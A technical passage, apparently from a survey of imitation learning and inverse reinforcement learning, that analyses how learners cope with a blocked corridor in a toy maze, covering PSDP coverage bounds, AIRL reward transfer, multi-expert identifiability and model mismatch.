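The expert's recording supplies one start for each step: S at step 1, the four upper cells at steps 2 to 5, and G from step 6 on. PSDP begins at G, where waiting earns 1 per step. It then learns to move forward from U4, U3, U2 and U1 in turn, and from each of these starts the learner reaches G in time to earn 5. At step 1 it tries the actions available at S. Waiting earns 0. Going down leads to L1, where the learner has had no training and so waits, which also earns 0. The two actions tie, and whichever one PSDP picks, the resulting policy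 earns nothing from S, a loss of 5.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare this situation to a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there.

The completeness error reflects the failure. At S, going up would be worth 5, because the upper cells are now well trained, while the best permitted action is worth 0. The shortfall is therefore 5 at S and 0 at every other start, and since S makes up a tenth of the starts, the average is 0.5. The worst case over policies and rewards can only be higher, so ε_Π is at least 0.5. The first term of the bound is then at least 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is enough to allow the loss of 5 that occurs. If the reward class allows any number between 0 and 1 on each cell, a reward of 1 on every upper cell and on G raises the shortfall at S to 9, the error to 0.9 and the first term to 9.

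This calculation treats "up" as a forbidden action. If the wall instead counts as a change in the dynamics, the theorem does not apply to the recordings, because the theorem assumes that the expert and the learner act in the same environment.

The failure also depends on what the learner does in untrained cells. If it chose at random between waiting and moving forward, going down would earn about 1.7 on average, and PSDP would choose to go down. A neural network that had learned to move forward in the upper corridor might do the same in the lower one. Ordinary starts would also help, because a FILTER learner with α below 1 would sometimes begin at S and could find the lower route by chance. This becomes less likely as the maze gets bigger and has more wrong turns.

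### Adding states from the lower corridor

Now suppose that someone has also recorded an agent taking the lower route, and that half of all starts come from this recording.

| Step | Expert's start | Added start | Choice after training | Reward from there on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | G | G | Wait | 5 |
| 5 | U4 | L4 | Forward | 5 |
| 4 | U3 | L3 | Forward | 5 |
| 3 | U2 | L2 | Forward | 5 |
| 2 | U1 | L1 | Forward | 5 |
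| 1 | S | S | Down | 5 |

When PSDP reaches step 1, going down leads to a trained cell and earns 5, so the learner chooses it and the loss is 0. PSDP needed only the states in the added recording and learned the actions itself, so the recorded agent could have been slow or clumsy as long as it passed through the lower cells.

But the bound does not improve. S still makes up a tenth of the starts, "up" is still forbidden there, and the class still contains policies that wait in the lower corridor. The completeness error is a worst case over all policies, so it is still at least 0.5 and the first term is still at least 5. For the policy that PSDP finds, the shortfall under the true reward is 0, because going up would earn no more than going down. The bound does not reflect this because ε_Π is fixed before training begins.

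An older property of PSDP explains the success better. PSDP competes with every policy in the class whose states the reset distribution covers. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use this in an ideal case, with unlimited expert recordings, perfect reward learning and starts drawn exactly from the states of the best realizable policy, π*:

$$J(\pi_E, r^*) - J(\bar\pi, r^*) \le \big[J(\pi_E, r^*) - J(\pi^*, r^*)\big] + H^2\epsilon$$

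The completeness error has disappeared. The term in brackets is the loss the learner cannot avoid because of its limitations, and it is 0 in the maze.

This follows directly if the learner trains on the true reward. With rewards from the reward player, the same argument shows only that the learner's worst-case gap comes close to the value of the game, which is 4 when rewards depend on cells alone. In this maze, a worst-case gap close to 4 still means that the true loss is small. The learner can never visit the upper cells, so a reward of 1 on those cells and on G always produces a gap of 4 plus the true loss, and the worst-case gap is at least that large.

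Individual rounds may still go badly. Suppose every cell starts with a reward of 0.5. While the learner takes the lower route, the reward player raises the rewards of the upper cells and lowers those of the lower cells. It leaves the rewards at S and G unchanged, because expert and learner spend equal time there. Once the lower cells are worth 0, going down earns 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3, while waiting at S for ten steps earns 5, so the learner switches to waiting. The reward player then lowers the reward at S and raises the one at G until the lower route is better again. This is why the guarantee applies to the average over many rounds and why GUITAR needs a validation step to pick one policy.

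### How much coverage is enough

The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a target policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the reset data. Here the target is the best realizable policy, which spends a tenth of its time in each lower cell.

| Starting states | Share in each lower cell | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Lower route only | 0.1 | 1 |
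| Half expert, half lower route | 0.05 | 2 |
| Half expert, half from an agent that takes the lower route once in ten episodes and otherwise waits at S | 0.005 | 20 |
| Expert only | 0 | Infinite |

In this maze, a coefficient of 2 at most doubles the effect of search errors. One missing cell is enough to make the coefficient infinite, which removes the guarantee. For example, if the recordings skip L3, the learner waits there, so moving forward from L2 looks worthless, and so does every earlier step.

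Espinosa-Dice and colleagues try to turn this into a rule for when offline data help. They first stated the condition for coverage of the expert:

$$C_B\left(\epsilon_\Pi^{\text{mix}} + \epsilon_\Pi^{\text{mix}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N+M}}\right) < \epsilon_\Pi^{\text{mix}} + \epsilon_\Pi^{\text{mix}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}, \qquad C = \ln\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal R|}{\delta}$$

N is the number of state-action pairs from the expert, M is the number from the offline data, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ε_Π^mix is the completeness error for the combined starts. C_B is the coverage coefficient of the offline data alone. In the later version, Corollary 5.1, it measures coverage of the best realizable policy instead of the expert, and it must be finite and at least 1. The practical conclusion is that a lot of mediocre data from a robot with the learner's body may be more useful than data from an expert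 the learner cannot copy.

The inequality gives that conclusion little support. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between coverage and the richness of the policy class, but the completeness error multiplies every term and cancels. What remains is a comparison of sample sizes:

$$C_B < \frac{1+\sqrt{C/N}}{1+\sqrt{C/(N+M)}}$$

With a thousand policies, a thousand rewards and δ = 0.05, C is about 16.8. With 100 expert pairs and 10,000 offline pairs, C_B must be below about 1.35. With 10,000 of each, it must be below about 1.01. If the offline agent in the maze takes the lower route in half its episodes and otherwise waits at S, C_B is 2, and the condition can hold only with fewer than 17 expert pairs. Yet the added states reduce the loss from 5 to 0 however many expert recordings there are. These results are consistent because the condition is sufficient but not necessary,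 but the corollary does not account for the main benefit of offline data when a route is closed.

The full finite-sample result, Theorem E.5, still depends on how well the offline data cover the expert. Recordings of the lower route contain no upper cells, so the coverage coefficient is infinite, and the theorem instead uses a term for the expert's data alone. That term contains the completeness error of at least 0.5, so the bound stays at 5 or more. It is also too small, because one step of the derivation omits the weights of the two data sources. Restoring them multiplies it by (N + M)/N, which is 11 when there is ten times as much offline data as expert data.

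The proof sketch for Corollary 5.1 replaces the expert with the best realizable policy by adding a term for the distance between their state distributions. That distance is small when the learner can nearly follow the expert. In the maze, the L1 distance is 0.8 out of a possible 2, and more data will not reduce it. The advice to start from states on a route the learner can take is sound, but PSDP's older guarantee supports it better than the corollary does. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also tested this advice directly in a maze, where only the learner with offline starts reached its goal.

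### Exploring without a second set of recordings

Better starts require data from a route the learner can take and a way to begin episodes partway along it, and both may be hard to get. Simulators usually allow episodes to begin there, but a real robot may not. For settings that don't allow it, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let a cloned policy act first and hand over to the learner wherever it ends up. In the closed maze, though, a clone of the expert would never leave S, so the learner would still start there.

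*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead puts the expert's transitions into the learner's memory of past experience. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of the expert's states. This sped up learning on standard simulated robots. With the corridor closed, though, the method would estimate S's value as if the learner could still go up.

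An *exploration bonus*, which does not rely on the expert's route, adds reward for visiting unfamiliar states and fades as they become familiar. *MobILE* (2021) explains why this suits imitation. A discriminator penalises the learner for going where the expert never went. The bonus cancels that penalty in unfamiliar states, so the learner can explore them, and the full penalty returns once they are familiar. In the maze, S soon becomes familiar, and the bonus draws the learner through L1 and L2 to G. When the bonus fades, the learner is again penalised for entering the lower cells, and it will keep taking this route only if the reward at G outweighs those penalties.

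*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) gives a practical version. A neural network turns each state into a list of features, and the bonus is log(d + 1), where d is the distance to the k-th nearest state in the same batch. A state unlike the others gets a large bonus, which the algorithm adds to the learned reward.

Recent theory shows that exploration of this kind can be efficient. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe an algorithm called MB-AIL that learns a model of the dynamics. In each round it runs the current policy, updates the reward, and keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model that together promise the highest reward. This is exploration by optimism: either the promise is true, or the learner finds out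 something about the dynamics. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, then up to logarithmic factors the numbers required to come within ε of the expert are

$$\text{demonstrations} \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{practice episodes} \approx \frac{\sigma^2\, d\,\log|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where 𝒫 is the class of possible dynamics and d measures how long its members can keep disagreeing in new situations. The σ terms are variances of the total reward, so less random tasks need less data.

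Li and colleagues compare this with earlier results. They credit *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) with bounds of order d/ε² demonstrations and H²d³/ε² practice episodes for environments whose dynamics are linear in d known features. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves lower bounds on both the expert data and the interaction that imitation requires. The tree is still hard to explore because it has exponentially many states, and a bonus for visiting new ones would send the learner to each leaf in turn.

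The guarantee for MB-AIL does not cover a closed corridor. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy all lie in the classes the algorithm considers. If "up" is merely forbidden, the algorithm must still do as well as the expert under the rewards it tries during learning, and no permitted policy can do that when the reward is in the upper corridor. This problem arises even though the maze seems to meet the assumptions, since going down is optimal under the true reward. If the wall changes the dynamics, the recordings come from a different environment than the one the learner explores, whereas the analysis evaluates the expert under the learner's dynamics. One could probably prove a version that compares the learner with the best realizable policy, because optimism does not itself depend on the expert's route.

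### Mistakes that no policy can undo

A bonus for unfamiliar states can also lead the learner into states it cannot leave. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, like the work it builds on, does not account for this problem. On a cliff, one mistake ends the episode, however capable the policy. The completeness error does not capture this because it is averaged over the reset states, not the states the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

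In the earlier calculation, cloning made one mistake per thousand steps and lost about 5 over 100 steps because no mistake could be undone. If the learner could correct each mistake and lose only one step, its loss would be about 0.1. The completeness error is zero in both cases if the class contains every action.

Work on learners that can query the expert often uses *expert recoverability*, which measures how well the expert could repair an arbitrary mistake by the learner. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open whether this is the right measure when the learner cannot do what the expert does. For example, a person who stumbles on a narrow beam may regain their balance where a robot with stiffer ankles would fall.

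## When the expert's inferred reward carries over to a changed environment

The methods so far fit the reward while the learner practises in its own environment, so in the closed maze the reward player can always reward the upper corridor. The alternative is to fit the reward in the expert's environment, where both corridors are open. A learner could copy the expert exactly there, so misspecification doesn't affect the fitting. The learner then uses the fitted reward to plan a new route in the closed maze.

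An inferred reward may not carry over to a changed environment because many rewards fit the same recordings. These rewards lead to the same behavior in the open maze, but once the corridor closes, a learner following some of them runs into the wall.

### Shaped rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 1999 result about changes to a reward that leave the best policy as it was:

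$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves, so over a whole episode everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can speed up learning because a good potential rewards progress long before the agent reaches the goal.

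In the two-corridor maze, suppose γ = 1 and the potential rises by 2 with each step of progress, from 0 at S to 10 at G. Each move towards G then earns 2, waiting before reaching G earns nothing, and each step spent at G still earns 1. The expert's total rises from 5 to 15, and so does the total for the lower route. Going to G without delay is still best.

Now suppose the inferred reward can depend only on state and action. The algorithm can still include the shaping by using the next state under the expert's dynamics, so "up" at S earns Φ(U1) − Φ(S) = 2. If a wall keeps the learner at S, the learner can collect 2 at every step by choosing "up", even though it never moves.

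| Behaviour | True reward | Shaped reward on state and action | Shaped reward on state and next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert goes up, open maze | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Learner goes down, closed maze | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Learner pushes at the wall for ten steps | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The state-action reward fits the expert perfectly, but because it has the expert's dynamics built in, it makes pushing at the wall the learner's best policy. The version that depends on the actual next state avoids this, because staying at S gains no potential. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that shaping written with the next state preserves the best policy under all dynamics.

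As with the reward for going up in the first section, the harm arises only if the wall is treated as a change in the dynamics. If it is treated as forbidding "up" instead, the potentials cancel as before, although other errors in the reward can still mislead the learner.

### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular form:

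$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

The discriminator's output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, π is the learner's current policy, and f is the function to be learned. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so an ordinary discriminator becomes useless as a reward. Here f is still informative, because it must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

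At this point, f is not yet a reward worth transferring. Suppose the expert goes up at S nine times in ten and acts deterministically after that. Then f at S is log 0.9, about −0.11, for "up" and log 0.1, about −2.30, for "down". In the closed maze, pushing at the wall for ten steps gives a total reward of −1.05, while taking the lower route gives −2.30. A learner that plans with f therefore pushes at the wall unless the episode lasts 22 steps or more.

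AIRL's remedy is to split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The term h can absorb any shaping, so g can represent the task. After training, the learner uses only g in the new environment. With γ = 0.9 and endless episodes, the ideal h in the maze is the value of each cell, which is 10 at G, 9 one step before it, 8.1 two steps before it, and 5.9 at S. The ideal g is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, up to a constant.

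Fu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained AIRL finds this g if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a *decomposability condition*. Their Theorem 5.1 contains the main idea. Suppose the recovered reward r′ and the true reward r both depend only on the state and differ by shaping. In a deterministic environment,

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

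for every state s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step. The left side is the same for every action, so Φ must be the same at all of those next states. Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, Φ is constant, and the recovered reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

The maze passes this test because the agent can wait. U1 and U2 are linked because the agent can reach either from U1, and similar links join the rest. Without waiting, U1 would lead only to U2 and the chain would break. A reward of 2 at S, −2 at both U1 and L1, and 1 at G as before would then fit the expert's behavior, because each route passes once through S and once through either U1 or L1. But a learner stuck behind the wall would earn 20 by pushing at it for ten steps and only 5 by going down.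 If the expert could have waited, its best policy under this reward would have been to wait at S, so the recordings would have ruled the reward out.

Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because the shaped reward in the last column of the table depends on the next state and also gives the right policy under all dynamics. The claim does hold for rewards that are functions of the state and action. In an environment where every action leads to the same place, a state-only true reward makes all actions equally good, so a reward that was higher for one of them would be wrong there.

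Fu and colleagues' counterexample has three states. From S, action *a* leads to A and action *b* leads to B. Both states lead back to S, with a reward of 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. Shaping can move these rewards earlier, to the choice at S, so that *a* earns 1 and *b* earns −1. If the two actions then swap destinations, a learner using the shaped rewards keeps choosing *a*, which now leads to B, and loses 1 on every round trip.

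"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, AIRL, on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the learner could still use it after the transition probabilities were redrawn. With a state-action reward, the learner did only slightly better than chance after the change. A maze test in which a wall moved gave a similar result.

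### What the theorem takes for granted

If the true reward depends on actions, for example because it penalizes effort, g cannot represent it. Using a state-only reward can lower performance even when the environment is the same in training and test. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. The drop was much smaller on three other tasks.

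*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists four requirements for AIRL to recover the reward: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, data that cover enough linked states, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium of the game. Random dynamics need a further condition because, when one action can lead to several states, the equation above constrains only the average potential of those states, and different potentials can have the same average.

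The coverage requirement is the hardest to meet in the maze. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in places the expert never visits. Our expert never enters the lower corridor, so its route is still the best one under a reward of −2 on each lower cell and 1 at G. This reward depends only on the state, but in the closed maze it gives the lower route −8 + 5 = −3 and waiting at S 0, so the learner prefers to wait.

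Theorem 5.1 seems to exclude this reward only because it assumes that the recovered reward explains the expert's preferences among all actions in all states. Most of the theory satisfies this assumption with an *entropy-regularised* expert, who earns a bonus for randomness and so acts like the Boltzmann-rational expert described earlier. Such an expert would sometimes go down, which would show that the lower cells are harmless, whereas an expert who always goes up provides no evidence of this.

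### Two re-analyses of AIRL

Later researchers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this to the algorithm that trains the learner. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular choice, rewards the policy for being random. The paper proves that the recovered reward then contains an extra term, a multiple of the average of log π at the next state. This term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old environment. The paper recommends recovering the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which it treats as having no such term, and using SAC to train in the new environment.

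The extra term arises because the expert in the theorem maximises reward alone, while the learner also maximises randomness. If both have the same objective, as in Fu and colleagues' analysis, the term cancels. The theorem therefore supports using the same objective for the expert and the learner, but it does not show that SAC can never recover a transferable reward.

They also replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. With I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states, they require

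$$\mathrm{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

Their motivating example has three states, two of which the agent can never leave, while the middle one leads to all three with equal probability. All the states are linked, yet the rank is 1 instead of 2. If the middle state's transitions are random, this is a real gap in the decomposability condition, for the same reason that random dynamics need an extra assumption. But if the middle state has three actions, each with a deterministic outcome, Fu and colleagues' argument holds and the potentials must be equal. P is the same matrix in both cases because it averages over the expert's actions.

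The new condition does not guarantee recovery either. The maze without waiting satisfies it, since every route ends at G, but the reward of 2 at S and −2 at U1 and L1 fits the expert's behavior there and fails behind the wall. The error in the proof is a step that takes an equation for the difference between the two rewards and sets that difference to zero, which is close to assuming the result.

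Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the rank condition and describe it as both necessary and sufficient. They treat the unknown transition matrix as random and show that the condition almost always holds in large environments. They conclude that the training algorithm, not AIRL's framework, causes poor transfer. However, in their basic model every state can lead directly to every other with similar probability, unlike in a maze, where each cell leads only to its neighbours. They extend the result to a limited number of known obstacles. Their advice to use PPO first and SAC afterwards may still be good, but it has to rest on their experiments, because the theory does not rule out the framework as a cause of poor transfer.

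### Why one environment is not enough

Without the state-only assumption, a reward in our maze assigns a number to each action in each state, 20 in all: three for S, two for each of the eight corridor cells and one for G. Shaping has one free number for each of the ten cells, so even if we knew an entropy-regularised expert's policy perfectly, we could not detect a ten-dimensional subspace of changes to the reward. One of these dimensions adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless, but the other nine can matter once the dynamics change.

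Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from repeated choices, and Kang proves that their standard model is equivalent to the entropy-regularised one. A traditional solution is to fix part of the reward by assumption, such as that one action earns a known amount in every state, but the assumption has to be true. Suppose we assume that waiting always earns 0, which is false at G. With γ = 0.9, shaping can satisfy this assumption by moving the whole reward for staying at G to the step into G, which then earns 9. The reward still works with a wall at S, but with a wall between U4 and G, a learner at U4 earns 9 every time it pushes against it.

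A second way to remove the ambiguity is to watch experts with the same reward in two different environments. Each environment has its own subspace of reward changes that can't be detected from the expert's behavior, and only changes in both subspaces remain ambiguous. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) builds on earlier work showing that two experts are enough to recover the reward up to a constant if the subspaces share only constant shifts.

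One wall reduces the ambiguity in the reward only slightly. Suppose a second expert demonstrates in the maze where "up" leaves the agent at S. The two mazes differ in the outcome of one state-action pair, so comparing them rules out only potentials that differ between S and U1. This reduces the ambiguity from ten dimensions to nine. Each further pair with a changed outcome can remove at most one more dimension, so the mazes would have to differ in at least nine pairs to leave only the constant.

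Even full separation may not be enough with real recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two environments that meet the earlier condition, since their subspaces share only the constant, but in which actions have almost no effect on the next state. The experts therefore act almost at random, and the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behavior nearly as well as the true reward does. A learner that uses the recovered reward does badly in a third environment where its actions matter.

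They measure how far apart the subspaces are by *principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two planes. Two planes through the same point in ordinary space always share a line, and the angle between them shows how close they are to coinciding. Here the shared line consists of the constant rewards, so the first principal angle is always zero and the second, θ₂, is the one that matters. Noisy recordings from each expert confine the reward to a thin slab around that expert's subspace. The smaller the angle between the slabs, the longer their overlap and the further the inferred reward could be from the true one.

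Theorem 3.10 turns this picture into a bound. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the learner's loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_{\mathcal R}\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ depend on the form of the randomness bonus and on the problem. Compared with an angle of 90°, an angle of 10° makes the bound about 66 times larger, and 1° about 6,600 times. In the example with one wall the angle is zero, because the mazes share more than the constant, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

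The constants are also very large. With the usual entropy bonus, they include a factor of |A|^(2+H) · exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the strength of the bonus. For three actions, H = 10 and R = τ = 1, this factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential. With either bonus, the bound gets worse as the expert becomes more predictable, and it does not apply to an expert who always goes up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these worst-case conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

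Experiments in a windy grid support the general idea. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the reward had to transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions. Transfer improved as stronger winds widened the angle.

For a single expert, Theorem 3.11 guarantees that the inferred reward transfers approximately to nearby dynamics, where nearness is measured by the largest principal angle. The paper bounds the sine of that angle in terms of the difference between the transition matrices. For the one wall in our maze, with three actions per cell and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 23. Since a sine is never greater than 1, the bound cannot show that the closed maze is near the open one.

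In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer from one expert to one known target, using a normalisation like the economists' to fix the reward. They solve the equations for both environments jointly, because estimating the reward first and then planning carries errors from the first stage into the second. The joint method cancels the direct effect of small errors in solving the expert's equations, though sampling errors from both environments remain. Its guarantee requires expert data that cover the states a good policy visits in the target. For the closed maze, the data would have to cover the lower corridor, where our expert never went.

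### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Since the environments matter so much, it makes sense to choose them. Moving a few obstacles costs a laboratory less than paying a skilled person to record more demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees for an algorithm that picks the dynamics under which the expert performs. They hold for a finite list of possible dynamics, an entropy-regularised expert, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

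The algorithm has two phases. In the *warm-up*, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn. After that, each round works as follows.

1. Fit the reward weights to all the recordings so far.
2. For each environment, estimate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. This is the *information* the environment provides, and it is zero for changes that amount to shaping or that affect only unreachable states.
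3. Compare this with the information already collected. The *information gain* is large if an environment reveals something about the reward that earlier ones left uncertain.
4. Request the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain.

The proof requires the warm-up because the information in step 2 depends on the true reward, so the reward estimate must be roughly right before it can guide the choice.

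After n rounds with m recordings each, the worst loss over the listed environments is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}$$

Here d_U is the number of independent features of the reward that the environments can together reveal, and d⋆ is a related quantity that allows for noise. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the loss. The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. When the environments are taken in turn, the corresponding bound grows with the length of the list. An environment outside the list has an additional error, caused by aspects of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot remove it.

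The warm-up in the theorem is far too long to use. Its length grows with the fourth power of the horizon. For ten-step episodes, with features and temperature scaled to 1, it takes more than 9,000 demonstrations even in the most favourable case. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues instead used a third of their 100 demonstrations for the warm-up. They randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, trained on ten sets of dynamics and tested on 1,000 new ones. In some training sets, the ten dynamics differed from one another by similar amounts, and in others by uneven amounts. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

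| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, using several environments made the largest difference, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice helped more in random mazes and when some environments were nearly redundant. The last two rows show that rewards do not always transfer better than policies, since a reward inferred from a single environment did worse under new dynamics than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour.

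This may not be worth the effort for one learner behind one known wall. If the expert can demonstrate in a maze with that wall, the expert will take the lower route and the learner can imitate it. Varied demonstrations are more useful when the wall's position is not known in advance, or when many learners will face different walls.

### From the right reward to a new route

Even if the inferred reward carries over correctly, so that the learner in the closed maze is rewarded only for reaching G, it still has to find a way there. In the previous section, PSDP trained on exactly this reward from the expert's states and earned nothing when started from S. A correct reward also doesn't make the hidden leaf in the tree any easier to find.

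The transfer theorems leave out the search for a good policy in the new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume access to an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and they define transfer by the performance of the optimal policy in the new environment. Villin and colleagues work with environments small enough to solve by calculation, and need an optimal policy for every set of dynamics. Hao and colleagues learn from recorded transitions in the target environment, which must cover the states a good policy would visit.

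AIRL even discards its shaping term h, which could help the learner. This term holds the value of each cell, and using it as a potential on the next state would not change the learner's best policy. In the closed maze, the shaped reward would give no penalty for going down from S but a penalty of 0.59 for each step spent waiting or pushing at the wall, so the learner would have a reason to go down long before it first reached G. This works only if h is accurate in the lower corridor, which again requires an expert who sometimes went there. It also depends on where the wall is. If the wall is between U4 and G, h makes both corridors look equally good from S, and a learner that follows it upwards discovers only at U4 that the corridor is blocked.

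## When the learner has the wrong model of the expert's situation

Fitting the reward in the expert's environment, as in the previous section, requires a model of that environment. Sometimes the learner has only the recordings and its own surroundings, so it assumes the expert was in the learner's maze. In the two-corridor maze, it then has to explain why the expert walked through a corridor that is blocked in its model.

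### A recording that the learner's model rules out

Many methods choose the reward that makes the recordings most probable. The probability of a recording has two factors for each step:

$$P(\text{recording}\mid r)=\prod_t \pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

π_r is the policy an expert with reward r would follow, and P comes from the dynamics. In the closed maze, "up" at S leads back to S, so the recorded step from S to U1 has probability zero. This makes the product zero for every reward, so the method cannot distinguish between rewards.

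Implementations often keep only the first factor, since the second does not depend on r. The calculation then runs but gives a bad answer. Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert and a state-only reward. In the closed maze, "up" and waiting both leave the agent at S, so the model gives them the same probability, at most one half each. The fit approaches that limit by making S very attractive or the lower corridor very unattractive, so a learner that plans with this reward stays at S.

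The impossible step at least shows the learner that its model is wrong. The learner gets no such sign if the wall blocked the upper corridor in the expert's maze and the learner's model has both corridors open. The expert always goes down, and every recorded step is possible in the learner's model, so the learner infers that the expert dislikes the upper corridor, even though the expert had no choice.

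Another approach is to find a policy that matches the expert's state distribution. No policy does this in the closed maze, because none reaches the upper cells. Viano and colleagues test whether a match exists by writing the required flow between states as linear equations and checking that they have a solution. The closed maze fails this test. But a match may not exist even when the test is passed, because the equations allow negative probabilities. Suppose the expert reaches a state with probability 0.9, and the learner's two actions reach it with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Weights of −1.5 and 2.5 on the actions solve the equations, but no real policy can match the expert, because its probabilities can't be negative.

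The learner could also discard what it cannot reproduce. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that predicts which action would produce each recorded step and outputs "None" if no action could. The method then uses only the demonstrations the learner can follow. In the maze, it would discard the only recording.

### How much a mismatch can cost

Viano and colleagues assume that the learner knows how much time the expert spends in each state but not the expert's dynamics, and that it practises only in its own environment. The learner uses *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which chooses the most random policy among those that match the expert's state distribution.

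They compare two such learners. One imitates an expert who acted in the learner's environment, and the other imitates an expert who acted under different dynamics. If π₁ and π₂ are the resulting policies, their total discounted rewards in the learner's environment satisfy

$$|J(\pi_1,r^*)-J(\pi_2,r^*)|\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d(T_L,T_E)$$

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the distance between the two dynamics, as defined in the first section. This distance depends only on the state-action pair where the dynamics differ most.

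Because the reward depends only on the state, a learner that matches the expert's state distribution earns exactly what the expert earned in the expert's environment. If it earns less than the other learner, that is because its own environment allows more reward than the expert earned.

An example with three states shows how this happens. From the start, a good action leads to a state worth 1 per step and a bad action leads to a state worth −1 per step, and the agent can never leave either state. In the learner's environment, the good action always works. In the expert's environment, it leads to the bad state 10% of the time. To match the expert's record, the learner takes the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected discounted return by 1.8.

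Viano and colleagues use this example to show that their bound is tight. The loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, but the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss, because the loss in this example lacks one factor of the effective horizon. In a variant where the agent earns 1 per step at the start and risks falling into the bad state at every step, the loss approaches the bound as that risk shrinks.

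For a single wall, d is 2 and the bound is 0.9 × 100 × 2 = 180, although no policy can earn more than 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.11, which means that no action can have more than about a 6% chance of leading somewhere different. The best policy earns about 5.9 in both mazes, so the wall causes no loss of reward. The bound does not capture this because it depends on how much the wall changes one transition, not on whether another route exists. It also assumes that a matching policy exists, which is false in the closed maze.

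### An opponent that supplies the expert's bad luck

Viano and colleagues' robust algorithm adds an opponent that takes control at each step with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst action for the learner.

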